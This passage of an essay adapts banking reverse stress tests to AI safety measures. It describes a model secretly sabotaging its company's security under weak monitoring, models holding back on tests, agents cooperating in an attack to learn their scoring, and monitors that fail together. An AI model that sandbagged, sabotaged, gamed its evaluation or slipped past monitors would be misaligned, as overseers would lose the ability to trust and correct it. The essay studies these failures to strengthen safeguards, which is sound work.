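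Two other ideas sound similar but have different aims. *InvThink* (2025) trains language models to list possible harms before they answer a question. Claims Journal's *UK Lawmakers Call for AI Stress Tests on Banks as Risks Mount* (2026) reports a demand to test what AI could do to banks, not whether AI developers' safeguards work.

### The procedure

A reverse stress test of an AI safety measure, built from the banking method, would have five steps:

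1. Name the measure and write down exactly what people claim it achieves.
2. Choose a harmful outcome, and suppose that it happened even though the measure gave a reassuring result.
3. Work back to the conditions that would have allowed this.
4. Sort the assumptions behind the claim into those that the people relying on the measure had already stated and those they had not, and note which ones anybody has checked.
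5. Test each unchecked assumption, or change the measure so that it no longer depends on it.

The failure point has to include the test's reassuring result. Otherwise the team can explain the failure by supposing that somebody forgot to run the test, and learn nothing about the test itself.

Fault trees can help with the third step. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) defines a "minimal cut set" as the smallest combination of failures that would produce the outcome. A set with only one member deserves attention first, because one false assumption would be enough to cause the harm.

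Two rules from the European Central Bank's 2026 exercise carry over. The first prohibits assuming outside rescue, so a developer could not count on a government, a cloud company or the victim's own defences to stop the harm. Banks might get such help, but AI developers often would not, since, as Mehta points out, nothing can contain a spreading misaligned system the way central bank lending can contain a panic.

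The lack of a rescue might also discourage the authority from testing thoroughly. Judge, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, attributes the rigour of the 2009 US test partly to the $700 billion that Congress had already given the Treasury. An authority that found a grave flaw in a widely used model would have no comparable fund.

The other rule is to judge fallback measures as if every developer needed them at once. Suppose one trick defeats the safeguards of five developers' models, and each developer plans to have the same outside firm retest its model within a week. If the firm can test two models a week, the fifth developer waits until the third week. Mehta lists other things developers may share, including cloud providers, training data, evaluation suites and software tools.

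Many developers would name withdrawing the model as their last resort. In *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety*, the researcher Tegan Maharaj doubts that people would use an off switch without a working human backup, because the economic cost would be too high. A developer could check this by asking its largest customers how they would manage for a week without the model or any similar one. Withdrawal may also come too late. If RobotCorp suspends its coding agent, the robots the company has already shipped still contain the faulty code.

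### A cleared model helps an attacker

Suppose a company tests a new model on 100 practice hacking tasks. Because the model solves 30, below the company's limit of 50, the company releases it without special safeguards. The claim is that the model can't give serious help to criminals who lack expertise. The failure point is an attack six months later in which an unskilled group shuts down a hospital's computers, and investigators conclude that the group could not have done it without the model.

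The test measured what the model did on one occasion, but the claim is about what the released model can do for an attacker. If the limit was set at the right level, and the model was below it in the test but above it in the attack, then something must have added to its measured ability. This could happen in three places, or the limit could be wrong.

| Where the gap could be | Assumption | A way to check it |
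|---|---|---|
| In the test | The testers got the model to do its best | Give an outside team better tools and more attempts |
| Between the test and a real attack | The practice tasks cover the skills that attackers need | Run a realistic exercise in which novices work with and without the model |
| After the test | The released model, with the tools attackers add to it, is no stronger than the one tested | Repeat the test after every update and with the latest tools |
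| In the limit | A model that solves fewer than 50 tasks gives no serious help | Repeat the novice exercise with a model that scores just below 50 |

Every scenario that leads to this failure point must involve at least one of the four gaps, so the team knows where to look. The problem of omitted factors remains, because a gap can open in ways nobody has thought of.

Some of these assumptions are familiar. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that a valid assessment needs proper methods for bringing out a model's abilities. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) offers a checklist for this kind of argument, which includes whether the developer has considered attackers with undisclosed AI tools and whether the assumptions behind different safety cases are compatible. A developer may know such a list without having checked any of the items for its own model.

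The team can then make the scenario worse until the measure fails, as a bank would. The model would reach the limit if it solved another 20 tasks. Suppose an outside team with better tools raised an earlier model's score from 24 to 41. The same gain of 17 would leave this model only three tasks below the limit, so the team needs to test the assumption properly before release.

Repeated attempts are easier to overlook. If the model succeeds at a difficult task 2% of the time, there is an 82% chance that ten attempts in the test will all fail. An attacker who tries 200 times has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The company has therefore assumed that attackers won't try much more often than its testers did, and it may never have written this down.

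The company could also stop relying on the score by releasing the model only with the safeguards it would use for a more dangerous one. It should first check whether those safeguards would create another problem. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Windows on Theory, 2026), in effect a premortem for the whole development of AI, the computer scientist Boaz Barak warns that preventing one bad outcome may make another more likely. Restricting a model's hacking skills, for example, also keeps them from defenders, such as hospitals that can't afford full-time security staff. Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the end, though attackers may adopt it sooner.

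### The same measure and a misaligned model

Now suppose the company also uses the test to decide how closely to watch the model at work. Because the model scored low, the company lets it write code internally under automated monitoring alone. The company claims the model is too weak to do serious damage without the monitoring detecting it. This time the failure point is that the model has weakened the company's security systems over several weeks without anyone asking it to or noticing.

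This scenario needs more explanation than the attack on the hospital, where the criminals' motive is obvious. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an assessment of risk from autonomous AI has to explain how the model's abilities and permissions could lead to harm, why it might behave harmfully, and why the safeguards might fail.

| Assumption | Does the claim about attackers need it? | Does the claim about the model's own conduct need it? |
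|---|---|---|
| The test showed the model's full ability | Yes | Yes |
| The practice tasks cover the harmful skills | Yes | Yes, but the skills include hiding changes in code |
| The model in use is no stronger than the one tested | Yes | Yes |
| The limit is low enough | Yes | Yes |
| Attackers will not try much more often than the testers | Yes | No |
| Nothing serious can happen before release | No | Yes |
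| The monitors will not share the model's mistakes | No | Yes |
| Somebody has the authority and the time to stop the model | No | Yes |

The assumption about full ability appears in both columns but needs a different check in each. Better tools help when the testers were unskilled, but may not if the model recognised the test and held back. In the auditing game on hidden abilities, the auditors could not reliably tell which models were holding back. A model that held back would also make the claim about attackers false, so a developer worried only about criminals still has to consider this possibility.

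The timing of the test matters only in the second case. A check before release comes too late if the model has already been working inside the company for months.

Monitoring is reassuring if several monitors are unlikely to fail together. In a 2025 essay, Anthropic proposed "many largely-independent lines of defense" against misaligned models. If three monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions independently, all three miss one action in a thousand. But if 5% of harmful actions evade all three for the same reason, all three miss about 50 in a thousand, even though each monitor still misses 10%.

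Barak argues that current models show only "bounded misalignment", meaning that they may pursue a task in the wrong way but don't secretly pursue a different goal. On his account, a model and its monitor therefore won't work together against the company. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face eight days after Barak's essay appeared. The agents were apparently trying to learn how their test was scored, which fits his description, but the incident shows that separate agents can cooperate. Monitors can also fail without colluding, as Anthropic found when it tested some of its own on the Mythos 5 incident.

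The last row of the table concerns the people in charge. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, started with losses that a developer would want to prevent and used published safety frameworks and laws to model who controls what. They found about 50 gaps and questions. The documents named no person or body to carry out four important tasks, including pausing or restricting a model. The documents did name somebody who could expand a model's use before an audit, but nobody who could reduce it. The study describes a generic developer, and companies may have assigned these tasks without saying so.

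Carlucci and colleagues also question whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds would take 180 actions in that time.

Developers have said little about the assumptions in the right-hand column. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 developers. Ten scored 10% or less for stating the assumptions that their safeguards against loss of control depend on. Only Google DeepMind explicitly acknowledged that there were such assumptions, and it did not list them for particular safeguards. The scores reflect what developers had published by 2025, so a developer may have done better in private or since then.

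Barrett and colleagues show how a company can remove an assumption it can't test. In RobotCorp's safety case, reviewers check the code the agent produces, and physical limits on the robots work whatever the agent can do, so the company doesn't have to measure how capable the agent is. It does have to assume that reviewers stay careful when they have a lot of code to approve. That assumption is also uncertain, but the company can test it by adding faulty code to the review queue and counting how much the reviewers approve.

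### Where the comparison breaks down

A bank can express any loss in money and compare it with its capital, but AI developers have no such unit, and they define severe harm very differently from one another. In the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed, xAI's threshold for misuse was more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI set its bar for severe harm much higher, at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. No developer said what probability of such harm it would accept. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* still urged Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones.

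A reverse test does not need a common unit of measurement, only a clear description of the failure. The British rule for banks started from a loss of market confidence, which nobody can measure exactly. Without a common unit, however, companies' results are harder to compare, because a developer that starts from a thousand deaths may never examine the smaller failures that another developer would find.

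A made-up unit could even hide an assumption. Mehta would estimate the harm a model could do by multiplying its training compute by two factors between 0 and 1, one for its autonomy and one for its reach. A model in a sealed test environment would have a reach close to zero, although Mehta sets a small minimum for capable models. Suppose the company enters 0.01 because it believes the test computers are offline. If they are connected and the true figure is 0.5, the model could do fifty times as much harm as calculated.

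Data on losses are also scarce. Security specialists have decades of records on cyberattacks, but Carlucci and colleagues note that no catastrophic loss of control has ever happened, so there is no past rate to estimate a probability from. The absence of a disaster is weak evidence of safety, because five years without one are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a chance as high as 45% a year. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) adds that experts disagree about the structure of the scenarios as well as the numbers.

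This makes it harder to judge whether a scenario is plausible, which was already the weakest step for banks. It matters less for checking individual assumptions. For example, a tester can find out whether a computer is connected to the internet without knowing how often AI causes catastrophes.

The European Central Bank could compare 110 banks, whereas Stelling and colleagues found only 12 developers with published frameworks. With so few companies, a shared weakness can easily be mistaken for normal practice. The frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic also let them consider competitors' safeguards when deciding whether their own were adequate, so one company could justify a lower standard by pointing to another's. Developers could still learn from one another, since the median developer scored 18% overall but one that adopted the best practice found anywhere in the group would have scored 54%.

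Legal powers over AI developers are newer and narrower than those over banks. California's law on advanced AI allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, so a developer can limit its exposure by promising little. The EU's AI Act goes further and imposes legal duties on developers of the most capable models. In the United States, Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* (2026) argued in May that it was unclear what authority would let the president make developers submit to vetting. In June, Anthropic asked Congress to require independent tests of the most powerful models and to let the government block or delay dangerous releases (Quartz, 2026). Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised a proposal from OpenAI for leaving the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors mostly for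 others to develop.

Customers could put some of the missing pressure on developers. The Bank of England and the British government are considering a common testing regime for general-purpose models, according to The Global Treasurer's *Why the UK is mulling a centralised testing regime for banking AI* (2026). About three-quarters of British financial firms use AI, and supervisors already have power over those firms. A bank could refuse to buy a model unless the developer disclosed the assumptions behind its safety tests. Barrett and colleagues say developers don't currently give customers a safety case for the model to build on.

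AI models also change faster than loan portfolios. A yearly test suits a bank, but a developer may update a model several times a year. RobotCorp's rule is better suited to this pace because each update suspends the agent's permission to add code until the new version passes the checks. However, an agent can also become more effective without an update, as it gets to know the company's code and reviewers, and the rule wouldn't trigger a new check.

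An AI model may recognise that it is being tested, a problem with no good precedent in banking. Bank managers have changed their loss models to get better results, but testing does not change how the loans themselves perform. Barak expects testing for scheming to become harder as models grow more aware of their situation, and recommends monitoring throughout training so that developers can catch the behaviour before models are good at hiding it. Developers can also treat a test score as the minimum a model can do, then ask whether their other safeguards would hold if the model were much more capable.

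### Paperwork, blind spots and attackers

Developers could turn the exercise into paperwork, as banks did with some of their stress tests before 2008. AI makes this easier, since a model can write a convincing list of assumptions in minutes. Barrett and colleagues worry about documents that look coherent but that nobody at the company understands. They suggest planting two or three errors in the analysis and requiring the decision-maker to find them all, without telling the decision-maker how many there are. In their trial run, the person playing the decision-maker admitted to not understanding where a probability of 1 in 10,000 in the safety case had come from, even though the decision depended on it. This shows how a test can surface an assumption, though it happened in a role-play with nothing at stake.

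Mehta considers a related objection, that bank-style ratios and tiers could make AI regulation look rigorous and so give false assurance. Mehta replies that the measures are provisional and that exercises will show whether they work. That is reasonable for a pilot, but it doesn't justify relying on the figures before anyone has run the exercises. A reverse test is less likely to give false assurance if it ends with checks that could fail, such as trying to load a web page from a computer that is supposed to be offline.

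Auditors may also share the developers' blind spots, since many of them read the same research and know the same people. Maharaj warns that a lack of diversity among decision-makers leads to groupthink. Most developers that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored near zero for commitments to look for unknown risks. An official list of assumptions could make these blind spots worse. American Action Forum's *The Evolution of Bank Stress Testing* argues that standard scenarios encourage banks to prepare for those scenarios and neglect other risks.

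Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts using their methods would reach different results. An authority could therefore have two teams work separately. If one team finds 12 hidden assumptions and the other finds 10, with 6 in common, they have found 16 between them. The capture-recapture method, which biologists use to estimate animal populations, gives an estimated total of 12 × 10 / 6, or 20, which leaves about four still to find. But if both teams tend to miss the same assumptions, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. The second team should therefore include people from outside AI, such as network engineers or accident investigators.

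The last objection is that a published failure scenario could help attackers. Maharaj makes this point about evaluations and demonstrations of failure in general. The danger depends on how much detail is published. An attacker who learns that several developers rely on one company's network settings knows where to look, but a working method of attack would be much more useful. Developers could give the full scenarios to an authority, fix what they can, and let the authority publish only how many companies had each weakness, as the European Central Bank did with its table of planned actions. Outsiders would then know less about any one company and would have to trust the authority to follow up. Secrecy can also delay the discovery of similar problems elsewhere. Anthropic started looking for the open connection in its own tests only after OpenAI had disclosed a break-in.
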